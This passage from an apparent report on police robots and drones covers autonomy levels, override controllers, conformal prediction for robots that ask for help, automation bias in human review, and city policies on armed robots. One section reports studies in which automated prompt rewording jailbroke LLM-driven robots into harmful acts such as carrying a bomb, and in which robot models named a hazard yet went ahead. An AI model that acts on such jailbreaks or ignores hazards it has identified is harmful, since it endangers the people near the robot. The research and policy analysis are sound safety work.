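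Engineers treat autonomy as a scale that starts with teleoperation. In assisted teleoperation, the operator steers, but software may help with part of the task, such as closing the gripper around an object. Under supervised autonomy, the operator sets a task, such as flying to an address, then watches and can override the robot. At the far end, which Isaacs and colleagues call executive control, the operator gives only a goal, such as patrolling a car park, and the software works out how to achieve it.

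One robot can be at different points on this scale for different functions. A drone may fly itself to a call while a human controls everything else, so calling it "human-controlled" is unclear without naming the function. The table lists control by function for two robots that police have used and one that Axon has proposed.

| Function | Dallas robot (2016) | San Francisco drones (2026) | Axon's school drones (announced 2022, 2025 version) |
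|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Operator | Software | Software |
| Following a person | Not needed | Software | Probably software |
| Identifying the target | Officers | Not reported | Not specified |
| Aiming | Operator, by positioning the robot | No weapon | Software |
| Firing | Officers | No weapon | Police |

Even on an unarmed robot, software that follows a man by keeping a box around him as he moves does much of the tracking needed to aim a weapon at him. When two pedestrians cross paths, the box may end up around the wrong one, and an operator who approved force against the first man would then fire at the second. A safer design would cancel the approval whenever the software loses its target or two boxes overlap, so that the operator has to identify the man again.

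### Approving a shot or setting a rule

Project ION's ethics board had good reason to want a ban on standing instructions. Someone who approves a single shot is judging a person he can see, while someone who tells a drone to fire at anyone holding a gun is judging a description and leaving the software to decide who fits it. A gun wired to a door works in much the same way, because it fires at whoever opens the door, even if its owner meant it for a burglar.

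The description will also fit people its author did not consider, such as a plain-clothes officer or a man lowering his weapon to surrender. Detection errors add to the problem. If software wrongly detects a gun on 5% of unarmed people, an armed drone with this instruction will fire at about ten of every 200 unarmed people it passes.

The one real advantage of standing instructions is speed. A gunman in a school may shoot someone every few seconds, and the link to a distant operator may fail. But a human could approve force against one identified attacker until that attacker drops the gun. This would save much of the same time without letting software choose new targets.

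Police1's *How to Buy Tactical Robots*, a guide for police departments, describes "autonomous intervention units" that can apply non-lethal force "under remote human supervision". It doesn't name a product or specify whether the operator must approve force or can only veto it. With only a veto, the software fires unless somebody objects in time, so a distracted operator would permit force that an approval rule would have prevented. A department should ask the seller which kind of supervision the robot uses.

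### The turret at Hebron

The Israeli army has the closest thing to such a weapon in regular use. In September 2022, the newspaper Haaretz reported that soldiers had installed a remote-controlled turret above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. That November, the Associated Press reported on similar turrets above the Aroub refugee camp. The weapons can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and use artificial intelligence to track their targets. The army said it was testing remote crowd control and that the Hebron system would not fire live ammunition.

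Michal Mor, chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, told the Associated Press that a human selects both the target and the ammunition. The software keeps the weapon aimed at a moving target. In the company's rifle sights, after a soldier locks onto a target and presses the trigger, the software also delays the shot until it predicts a hit. If the turrets work the same way, the software determines when they fire, perhaps after the person targeted has raised his hands.

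The manufacturer says a human still decides whom to shoot. Better aim should mean fewer stray rounds, which matters in a crowded camp. But it doesn't improve the choice of target, and it makes the weapon easier to use, which could lead soldiers to use it more often.

### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

Some limits on software can be much more reliable than human attention. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller runs the machine and a much simpler one stands by. A switch monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region where that controller can still keep it safe. Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, because the complex software can't do serious harm while the machine is inside that region. Boeing used a similar arrangement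 on the 777, whose backup flight software follows the control laws of the older 747.

On a police drone, the simple controller might only brake. If the drone flies at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at rate a, it needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At ten metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at five metres per second squared, that is 12 metres. At half the speed, it is 3.5 metres. The controller would start braking whenever anything solid came within that distance, however the main software had classified it.

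An override on a weapon could block any shot outside a permitted area. It should only be able to block shots, because an override that could also fire could shoot someone by mistake.

These checks work because the machine can measure the quantities they check. No simple controller can verify that a man intends to kill someone, so an override can limit where the machine acts on a wrong decision about a target but can't correct the decision. The override also depends on its own sensor, so it won't act if its range finder misses a thin wire or a person behind glass.

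### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

The software that identifies people and weapons needs a different check, one that detects scenes unlike any it has processed before. One way is to score how unusual each familiar picture is, then rank the new picture's score among them. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests doing this for each new observation. If only three of 400 familiar pictures are at least as unusual as the new one, its rank is (3 + 1)/(400 + 1), or about 1%. A robot that stops to consult a human whenever the rank is that low will also stop for about one ordinary scene in 100.

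The score may be misleading. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on small pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models scored the house numbers as more typical than the training pictures.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss many of the errors that matter to police, because the software can also be wrong about familiar scenes, such as a man holding a lighter outside a restaurant or a teenager with a bag of crisps.

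### How a robot can know when to ask

Conformal prediction deals with this second kind of error. It is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Engineers need a calibration set, meaning a collection of past cases with the right answer attached. They then follow three steps:

1. For each case, they take the model's confidence in the right answer and subtract it from one. A high result means the right answer scored badly.
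2. They sort the results from lowest to highest and choose a cut-off. With 400 cases and a permitted error rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 341st result, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
3. In a new case, the software keeps every answer whose result, calculated in the same way, is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the result for its right answer is equally likely to take any of 401 places in the sorted list. The right answer stays in the set if its result is among the first 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. Inaccurate confidence scores from the model make the sets larger but don't weaken this guarantee.

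Suppose the cut-off is 0.93, so the software keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.07. If it gives "gun" 0.80, "lighter" 0.15 and "phone" 0.05, it keeps both "gun" and "lighter". The robot must then ask a human, because the method guarantees only that the right answer is probably among the answers it keeps, not which one it is. If "gun" scores 0.95 and nothing else reaches 0.07, the software keeps only "gun" and the robot proceeds by itself.

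*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the first well-known robot of this kind. A language model listed and scored possible next steps, and the robot asked a human whenever more than one passed the cut-off. For example, someone in an office kitchen might tell it to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. With a target of 85% correct plans, the robot's plan was correct in 87% of cases, and it asked for help in 67%. Without help, its plans were correct in 62%. When sorting toy food over several steps, it met a target of 75% but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

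The robot met its guarantee in both tasks, but the guarantee is too weak for a weapon. For decisions about force, the important figure is how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking a human. The 87% success rate doesn't measure this, because it includes the cases in which a human chose the answer. The robot acted alone in only 33% of cases, and its plan was wrong in 13% of all cases. If all the wrong plans were ones it made alone, about 39% of the plans it made alone were wrong (13 ÷ 33). The real share may have been far lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%.

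Overall accuracy can also mislead when threats are rare. If one person in 50 is armed, software that labels everyone "unarmed" is right 98% of the time but misses every armed person. Engineers can fix this by calibrating the software separately on armed and unarmed people, which gives each group its own guaranteed limit on the error rate. A 1% limit for armed people would require at least 99 recorded cases of them. Most alarms could still be false because unarmed people far outnumber armed people.

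KnowNo also relied on an accurate description of the scene and an honest, competent helper. If the camera had missed the metal bowl, the robot would have had no reason to ask which bowl to use.

### Newer robots that ask

KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out whatever plan it settled on. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its software predicts the results of ten possible movements of a robot arm, and a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, chooses among them or answers "none of the above". If the only answer to pass the cut-off is a movement, the arm performs it. If several answers pass, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a human to take the controls.

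In a task that involved putting a cup into one of two bins, humans intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when disagreement among several models triggered the request. Asking questions also raised success with ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration. The intervention rates come from 40 trials and the success rates for ambiguous instructions from only 20. Even so, armed robots should copy the third response, which is to stop and hand over when no option is acceptable, because otherwise they will choose the least bad of several wrong actions.

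Long tasks need a stricter calibration. If a robot's set contains the right turn 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will contain all the right turns on a ten-step route only 60% of the time. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, therefore calibrate on the worst step of each route. They tested the method on software that follows written directions through scanned buildings:

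| When the software asked | Share of decisions on which it asked | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 possible moves remained | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 remained | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 remained | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The "helper" was the simulator, which had the correct route and never made a mistake. A police reviewer would sometimes choose wrongly, so the last rows are an upper bound on performance. Near-perfect results required help on more than two-thirds of decisions, so a human would be doing most of the navigating.

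A robot can also respond to uncertainty by turning back. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small wheeled robot that searches an apartment for an object and retraces its steps when no move scores above the cut-off. It found the object in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24 without calibration, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The guarantee was also modest, since it allowed an error rate of up to 45%.

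### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee in conformal prediction depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases. A department that calibrates its software on daytime summer calls has no guarantee for calls on a winter night.

Feliren and colleagues calibrated on buildings the software had trained on and tested it in new ones. Only one of six combinations of software and dataset met its target for whole routes. When they drew the calibration and test routes from the same pool, all six came very close to the target.

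Changing the robot can reduce its success rate as much as changing the scene. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the search succeeded 86% of the time when the camera had a 131-degree field of view, but only 40% of the time with a 69-degree camera and the same cut-off. Some of that drop must come from seeing less of each room, which recalibration would not fix. Even so, a department that replaces its cameras and keeps the old cut-off has no basis for quoting the old results.

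The theory limits how much the error guarantee weakens if engineers know how different the new cases are. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the model's errors, which is zero if they are identical and one if they don't overlap. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* derives a new bound on the error rate by adding about 2d − d² to the permitted rate. If the permitted rate was 5%, a fairly small change of d = 0.1 raises the bound to about 24%.

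Engineers can prepare for a change by widening the margin. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version of the method that stays valid for any change up to a chosen size. But somebody has to choose that size, and a gunman who stages a misleading scene could cause a larger change.

Letting a model see other models' answers can also break the guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that when language models saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer, the share of their answer sets that contained the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. The questions were the same as before, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not have caught the problem. A department that has several models vote on a threat should at least keep each model from seeing the others' answers.

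### Robots that take instructions in words

The methods above limit what software does when it is uncertain. Robots that take spoken or written instructions may also carry out an order they should refuse, even when the software is confident.

Some of the orders are discriminatory. In 2022 Andrew Hundt and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm blocks with faces printed on them and orders such as to put the criminal in a box. A face can't show that someone is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing. Instead it chose Black men about 10% more often than white men. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) then tested language models on robot tasks such as rescuing people, helping in the home and deciding how close to stand to a person. The models rated "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.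 They also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away someone's mobility aid.

Even an unarmed police robot might keep its distance from some residents and crowd others if its software rated people in this way. Nobody would have ordered it to discriminate, so a log of its instructions would contain no evidence of discrimination.

Language models refuse many dangerous requests, but users can often get past these refusals by rewording their prompts. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues automated this process and tested it on three robot systems that use language models, including a commercial robot dog. It produced every harmful action they sought, such as carrying a bomb to a chosen place.

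Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested 13 systems, all of them such models or close relatives, on instructions that would injure a person or create a hazard such as a fire. Ten model families produced unsafe actions every time, and OpenVLA, the best-scoring model named, did so in 95.67% of cases. The test counted any predicted movement above a very small threshold as unsafe, even if it was harmless. The figures show that the models almost never refuse, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people the robots would have hurt.

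Tests that examine a robot's movements find subtler failures. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluated 24 models and found that they often broke a safety rule while completing a task, for instance by pressing too hard. Rankings by success and by safety differed, so a department can't infer one from the other. Extra training on safety labels raised one model's safety rate from 85.0% to 90.8%, which still leaves about one run in 11 unsafe. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) used 66 base scenarios and found that changing the scene or the camera image reduced safety far more than rewording the instruction. This is a problem for police because they can standardise their commands but can't control the places they are called to.

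A robot may also fail to avoid a danger that its own software has identified. *SayDo* (2026) gave general-purpose models 11 laboratory and household tasks that each contained a hidden hazard. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had named the hazard before going ahead. A model's safety in chat also did not predict its safety when controlling a robot. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tested 16 models and found a similar gap between judging a risk and handling it. A seller's transcript of sensible answers to safety questions is therefore poor evidence that the robot will act safely.

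The test design in *HazardArena* (2026) would suit police departments choosing which robots to buy. It pairs a safe scene with an unsafe one that requires the same movements, so a robot can't pass as safe just because it lacks the skill to complete the unsafe task. A police version might pair a man holding a gun with a man holding a drill.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

Departments usually answer these worries by promising that a human will approve any use of force. This safeguard's effectiveness depends on how often that person overrules the machine when it is wrong.

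Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own judgement. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without one noticed 97% of the same events.

An experiment closer to police use of force gave a similar result. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers brief aerial images and asked them to identify enemies and civilians and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their judgements, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They knew no one would die, but the researchers had asked them to treat the decisions as real.

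Trained crews have made the same mistake with real weapons. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

People can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. A reviewer who has cancelled 50 false gun alerts may cancel the 51st without looking properly. Sometimes review works, as in Baltimore County, where the safety staff rejected the alert about Taki Allen within two minutes.

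These findings suggest that a system for approving force should treat the reviewer's first "no" as final. Holbrook's volunteers judged the picture before seeing the software's verdict, but changed their minds anyway. Under this design, force would require separate approval from the reviewer and the software, and the software's verdict could never turn a reviewer's "no" into a "yes". The system would miss more threats, since either the reviewer or the software could wrongly block a justified shot.

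The reviewer also needs information the software doesn't have. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of harmless people. If a reviewer with independent information catches nine in ten of these errors, 0.5% of harmless people are still wrongly flagged. If he sees only the same blurred video and catches four in ten, 3% are. A witness on the phone or a second camera angle might help him more than a sharper copy of the same video.

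Review also takes time. The two minutes in Baltimore County were quick for a school alert, but Campus Guardian Angel says a typical school shooting lasts 120 seconds. A department preparing for such attacks will be tempted to shorten the review until the reviewer only presses a button.

### One operator and many robots

The time available for review shrinks further when one person oversees several machines. Isaacs and colleagues cite scholars who predict that one officer could supervise dozens of robots. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate how many robots one operator can handle. If each robot needs attention for a time I and can then manage alone for a time N, the number is (N + I)/I. One operator could therefore handle four drones that each need ten seconds of attention after every 30 seconds alone.

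That estimate assumes that only one robot needs attention at a time. Suppose each drone needs urgent attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one of four drones needs it, the chance that at least one of the other three does too is 14% (1 − 0.95³). With 24 drones, the chance is 69%. Real emergencies also cluster, because several drones may be watching the same shooting.

A department could still let one pilot oversee several camera drones on quiet calls, but before anyone considers force, the pilot should hand the other drones to someone else or send them home.

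### Distance from the person on the screen

People disagree about how being safe from harm affects remote operators' judgement. Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game. They also warn that when several people share a decision from afar, each may feel less responsible, although a group in a quiet room might equally restrain a hasty colleague.

The classic evidence that distance makes harm easier comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Of 40 volunteers, 65% went to the maximum. The figure fell to 40% when the man was in the same room and to 30% when the volunteer had to press the man's hand onto the shock plate. Critics have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. The experiments also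 measured obedience to authority, so they bear most directly on an operator whose supervisor tells him to fire.

There is also good evidence that calm improves decisions about when to shoot. In 2012 Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans had 36 police officers respond to suspects on video who either drew a gun or surrendered. The officers shot surrendering suspects more often when a small cannon could fire plastic pellets back at them. An operator in a safe room faces no such threat, so he should make this mistake less often.

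The two results are compatible. Fear makes an officer more likely to mistake a harmless person for a dangerous one, while distance may make an operator more willing to hurt someone, whether or not the operator thinks that person is dangerous. If so, robots would do the most good in sudden, frightening encounters and the most harm in slow ones where a superior wants the incident over.

Neither experiment involved a police robot. A department could test the question directly by randomly assigning officers to meet the same actors either in person or through an unarmed robot with a dummy trigger, then counting how often each group fired at someone harmless.

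## Rules a police department sets for itself

A remote operator's readiness to use force also depends on what the department allows. Departments can decide in advance who may send a robot, for what purpose and with whose approval. San Francisco's police proposed such rules for lethal force in 2022. The city's Board of Supervisors approved them, then reversed its decision a week later.

### San Francisco's lethal-force clause

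A new California law required police to seek public approval for their military-style equipment, including robots. Har and Lauer recount that Supervisor Aaron Peskin first proposed banning San Francisco's police from using robots to apply force against any person. The department had no plans to arm robots with guns, but it wanted to be able to attach explosive charges to them to break through barricades or disorient suspects.

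The San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) proposed a clause, published by EFF (2022), that allowed deadly force by robot only when the risk of death "is imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD". The wording is muddled, because a risk can't outweigh an option. The department presumably meant that no other kind of force would work, but the clause did not require that. The same passage let police take robots to arrests, searches under a warrant, "critical incidents" and "exigent circumstances". EFF warned that police might define the last two broadly enough to include a protest.

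On 29 November 2022 the board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. It had added a condition that only the police chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise deadly force by robot, according to Grimes (2022), in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy*. Police also had to try other force or de-escalation first, or conclude that these would not subdue the suspect, so they could meet this requirement without having tried to talk to the suspect.

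Two days later, the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) classified the explosive charge as intermediate force, or one category higher if it caused serious injury or death. A commander has to decide before the explosion, so he can't rely on a category that depends on the result. The police in Dixmont, who expected only a wall to fall, would probably have chosen the lower category.

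Protesters gathered outside City Hall on 5 December. The next day the board sent the legislation back to committee to be reworded to rule out deadly force. This still appears to be the rule. Supervisor Dean Preston sent the police a formal inquiry in 2024 (48 Hills, 2024). The San Francisco Police Department's *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry* (2024) states that the equipment "will not be used as a deadly force option". The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved the department's latest yearly equipment report in a resolution, *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026). The department had 17 ground robots, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *AB481 Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2025 it deployed only its Throwbots, small robots that officers can throw into a room. It used them seven times, with no reported injuries or complaints.

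However, if the department still classifies a breaching charge as intermediate force, it could argue that the ban on deadly force doesn't cover one. Peskin's original wording would have ruled out that argument.

A separate order governs San Francisco's police drones. The police commission approved a new version by 5 votes to 1 on 14 October 2026, but it still needed the supervisors' approval (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*). The speakers who opposed it were mainly worried about privacy, according to CBS News' *San Francisco Police Commission meets over drone-related privacy issues*.

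In October 2022, Oakland's police proposed arming robots with shotguns, but they dropped the plan within a week, after a public outcry. Har and Lauer report that the department still intended to fit robots with pepper spray.

### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a neighbour tells a 911 dispatcher that the man in the flat upstairs has a rifle. Officers surround the building, the man doesn't answer the door, and a sergeant wants to send in a ground robot with pepper spray. The neighbour may be right, or the "rifle" may be a curtain rod. The officers may also have the wrong flat, or a child may be asleep in the next room. This example combines several policies because no single department has all of the checks described here.

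The sergeant first needs a permitted purpose. NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), the New York department's policy for its robot dog and two types of tracked robot, allows them in emergencies such as hostage-takings and barricades. It bars their use for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control and "immobilizing a vehicle or suspect". The last ban would have covered the operator in Lubbock who pinned a man under his robot. But applying these rules correctly depends on an accurate report. If the caller has described a curtain rod as a rifle, the call looks like one of the permitted emergencies.

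The sergeant then requests a drone. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Department Drone Policy Unit Order Issued to Technical Services Unit*, most requests go through the department's operations centre, and the drone programme's manager, a special operations lieutenant or a deputy must hear of them before anyone responds. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), a June text that the department has since replaced, required more. An officer who wanted a drone for a criminal investigation had to explain in writing his grounds, how long he needed it and why ordinary surveillance wouldn't do.

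Requiring officers to write down their reasons should discourage those who have none, but it does little to catch a false reason. On most forms, "neighbour saw a rifle" would be enough. A better form would record who saw the rifle, when, and whether anybody has since disputed it. With such an entry, police in Baltimore County would have known that three people had already rejected the alert about Taki Allen.

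The request then needs approval. In New York, a supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures*, a team commander approves or refuses each drone request. A supervisor can restrain an angry or impatient sergeant and may suggest waiting. He is less likely to discover that a reported rifle is really a curtain rod, because he probably heard about the rifle from the sergeant.

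The operator must also be qualified. New Orleans requires its drone pilots to hold the FAA's remote pilot certificate, which shows that they know the regulations and procedures for flying safely. The requirement should prevent some crashes, but the certificate doesn't show that a pilot can tell a rifle from a curtain rod in poor light. A department could test that, and measure its operators' error rates, with recorded footage of guns and harmless objects.

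Before using force, the officers should warn the man and try to talk him out. New York's robots have two-way audio, so an operator could tell him to come out with empty hands and listen to his reply. The man may explain about the curtain rod, which would give the officers evidence from someone besides the neighbour. But if he is deaf, asleep or doesn't understand English, the officers may take his silence for defiance.

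The operator also has to check for bystanders. The NYPD lists restricted camera angles and poor lighting among the usual limitations of ground robots, so someone may be in a room that looks empty on camera. Police could phone a neighbour, who may know whether a child lives there. San Francisco's lethal-force clause set no condition about bystanders.

Someone must be able to stop an armed robot from using force if its camera shows that a suspected rifle is a curtain rod. San Francisco's drone operators may decline any mission, or part of one, over policy or safety concerns. Los Angeles County's operators have "absolute authority to reject or ground flights", but only for safety reasons or a breach of FAA rules. The broader San Francisco rule would suit an armed robot better, because an operator could refuse a shot that was safe to fire but broke the policy. Neither rule helps if the operator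 also mistakes the rod for a rifle. Most of the volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments continued even though they could have stopped, and an operator may similarly hesitate to contradict a commander who has already approved the force.

Recordings help investigators work out whether a mistake happened because the picture was unclear or because the operator was careless. The NYPD keeps no video, sound or sensor data from its tactical robots, although some of them can record. This protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter, since footage the department never kept can't leak, as San Francisco's drone video did. But if a resident complained, investigators would have to rely on the officers' memories and whatever their body cameras had picked up. The June text in New Orleans instead required officers to upload all drone video to an evidence system.

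Medical aid limits the harm from any remaining errors. In Oceanside, California, paramedics must examine people after police use less-lethal weapons on them, and clear them or take them to hospital, according to The Coast News' *Oceanside police add two drones to military-grade inventory* (2026). A resident complained that the department's 52-page policy contained nothing about rinsing off chemical agents. Prompt aid is harder when police use a robot, because no officer is next to the person if they stop breathing. Police who sent a robot because the room seemed too dangerous to enter may also be slow to let paramedics in.

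Finally, someone reviews the deployment. Under the June text, a New Orleans drone pilot had to file a report by the end of his next shift, giving the reason for the flight, the approving supervisor, the outcome and any safety concerns. Reviewers could use such reports to identify a unit that repeatedly sends robots on weak evidence. But the form had no entry for whether the call that prompted the flight was accurate, and adding one would let the department begin to count its false alarms.

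### Weapons, autonomy and accuracy

The newest of these policies, in St. Louis, bars police drones from carrying weapons, and from using facial recognition unless the department adopts a new policy, according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday*. The city's police board approved the rules 4 to 1 on 4 November 2026, and the first drone flew within hours. Mayor Cara Spencer voted against them, partly because the commissioners had been given only about 48 hours to read them, according to STL.News' *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (2026).

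| Policy | Machines | Weapons | Control | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2022 (reversed in December) | Ground robots | Explosive charges as a last resort | Remote control by trained officers | Police may skip alternatives they expect to fail |
| New York, February 2026 | Ground robots | None | Manual throughout, by an operator at the scene | The department can add uses in an addendum |
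| New Orleans, June 2026 (replaced in July) | Drones | Any, with the superintendent's written approval | Pilot has final authority over a "semi-autonomous" drone on emergency calls | Emergencies, or a captain's approval |
| St. Louis, November 2026 | Drones | None | Operator at headquarters, with GPS guiding the flight | Facial recognition would need a new policy |

The New York and New Orleans texts contain no numerical accuracy requirement, and San Francisco's clause had none. Neither KBIA nor STL.News reports one for St. Louis. People make mistakes at some rate, as software does, so a department could limit how often its operators report guns that aren't there. Departments may think a number is unnecessary if people, not software, identify the suspect.

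The texts also don't specify how sure an operator must be that he has found the right person. The closest they came was a legal standard in New Orleans's June text, which allowed a drone search for a fleeing suspect where an officer had probable cause to believe the suspect was hiding in the area. That standard concerns the suspect's location, so it doesn't help an operator decide which of two men in similar coats is the suspect.

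New York limits autonomy most strictly, requiring an operator at the scene to keep continuous control. The other departments leave more to the software. An early draft of the San Francisco Police Department's new drone order, *Department General Order 10.12* (2026), defined a drone as an aircraft "controlled remotely or autonomously" and allowed only certified members to use one. That certification requirement doesn't determine which decisions the software may make while the operator watches.

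The restrictions on use in New York's policy only describe the robots, as "not designed for or equipped with any weaponry". A separate list of prohibitions, in the section on health and safety, states that nobody should use the robots as a weapon or to cause harm intentionally. Officers need that rule because a robot with no built-in weapon can still carry a bomb. The robots' arms can lift between 24 and 44 pounds, and the explosive charge used in Dallas weighed one pound. An officer who copied the Dallas plan could face administrative or criminal penalties for misuse.

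Each policy also covers only some machines. The drone rules in St. Louis and New Orleans would not have applied to the Dallas robot, which moved on the ground. Many departments have no clear rule. John Lindsay-Poland, who monitored the California law for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, told Har and Lauer that many approved policies were vague about armed robots. He thought some departments might assume they already had permission.

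### New Orleans changes its rule twice

In February 2024 the New Orleans police banned weapons "of any kind" on their drones. When a councilman asked in April 2026, a police captain said none of the drones were armed. That June, a revised manual on the department's website allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*.

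The June text named the person who could approve a weapon but set almost no conditions for approving one. Unlike San Francisco's policy, it did not limit the type of weapon or require an imminent threat to life. It did bar police from using drones to deploy "specialized weapons" against people at protests and special events. The text was stricter about surveillance than about weapons, requiring an officer to get a captain's approval and a search warrant before watching a suspect from the air.

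Another clause let officers depart from any procedure in the manual during an emergency or with a captain's approval, provided that somebody documented the approval within 24 hours. Taken literally, this would have let a captain approve a weapon in the superintendent's place, though the department may not have intended that.

Eye on Surveillance, a local activist group, noticed the new wording and began calling council members. The manual disappeared from the website on 30 June. Its replacement, dated 1 July, bans "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind" and is the latest published version. The department said that it would not arm its drones and that the June manual was a draft. However, the June manual was not marked as a draft and had its own revision date.

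The July manual also dropped the internal standards bureau's quarterly review of drone use, according to Kasakove (2026). In August the city council voted unanimously to require the department to send it quarterly reports on drone flights, which will include only what the department has recorded.

If the department changes its mind again, the manufacturer is unlikely to stop it. Skydio, which supplies drones to New Orleans, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on them. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, retreated from that promise in June 2026 and said that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the drones. He was talking about the military, but a police department could make the same argument.

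### What senior approval can and cannot prevent

Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, told 404 Media that using force would become much easier for officers if they could do it by pressing a button. Requiring a senior officer's approval makes it harder, because a sergeant has to justify the decision to someone outside the standoff. The public also knows whom to blame. The delay matters little in a siege. In Dallas, officers took 15 or 20 minutes to devise their plan, so a call to the chief would hardly have slowed them. In a school shooting, the same call might lead to more deaths, and a department would be tempted to give approval in advance.

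Dallas would have met San Francisco's rank requirement, since the chief approved the plan himself. He did not use the robot casually, whether or not he was right to use it. The rule's supporters could fairly claim that a rank requirement is meant only to prevent casual use.

But a chief usually knows less about the scene than the people asking for his approval. In the example of the flat, the neighbour told a dispatcher, who told the sergeant, who told a commander, and each may have left out some of the doubt. The chief may be the last to hear that nobody has seen the rifle for an hour. Automation bias could make this worse if the report came from software.

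Suppose a department receives 100 requests to use force by robot, of which 70 are justified, 20 are unnecessary and 10 are aimed at the wrong person. A chief who approves all the justified requests might reject 15 of the unnecessary ones, because he can judge from his office whether police could wait. If he relies on the same information as the sergeant, he might reject only one of the 10 aimed at the wrong person. He would then approve 84 requests, nine of them against the wrong person. The share aimed at the wrong person would rise from 10% of requests to 10.7% of approved uses, even though his review had prevented 15 unnecessary uses of force.

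To catch more of those mistakes, the chief needs evidence that the sergeant doesn't have. The first drone flight in St. Louis responded to a report of a man knocking on doors, and the operator found nobody. The operator could have missed him, but dispatch staff also contacted the caller, who confirmed that the man had left. A policy could require a similar call before anyone approves force.

The other objection is that departments don't reliably follow their own rules. Edith Romero of Eye on Surveillance and Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana examined about 1,000 New Orleans police drone flights from January 2025 to January 2026. They report in *Policy & Data Review of NOPD Drone Usage* (2026) that 94.1% of the records lacked the supervisor approval that the policy required, and 93.1% lacked incident details. The records of 187 later flights no longer had a column for the supervisor.

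Both groups want the city to suspend the programme. A missing entry doesn't prove that no supervisor gave approval, since officers may have recorded it on paper forms, which the groups had requested but not received. Officers would probably take more care over an armed robot than over a camera flight above a parade. Still, a department that can't show who approved nine in ten of its flights gives the public little reason to trust its promises about weapons. The department released a map of its drone use after the groups presented their findings to a council committee, according to Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026).

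A department's rules are also hardest to enforce against its own head. A captain can discipline a sergeant who skips a step, but nobody in the department outranks a superintendent who approves a weapon too readily. A firing lock-out like Project ION's would stop the sergeant from skipping the step, but it wouldn't stop the superintendent from giving approval too readily.

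## The law on force when no officer is in danger

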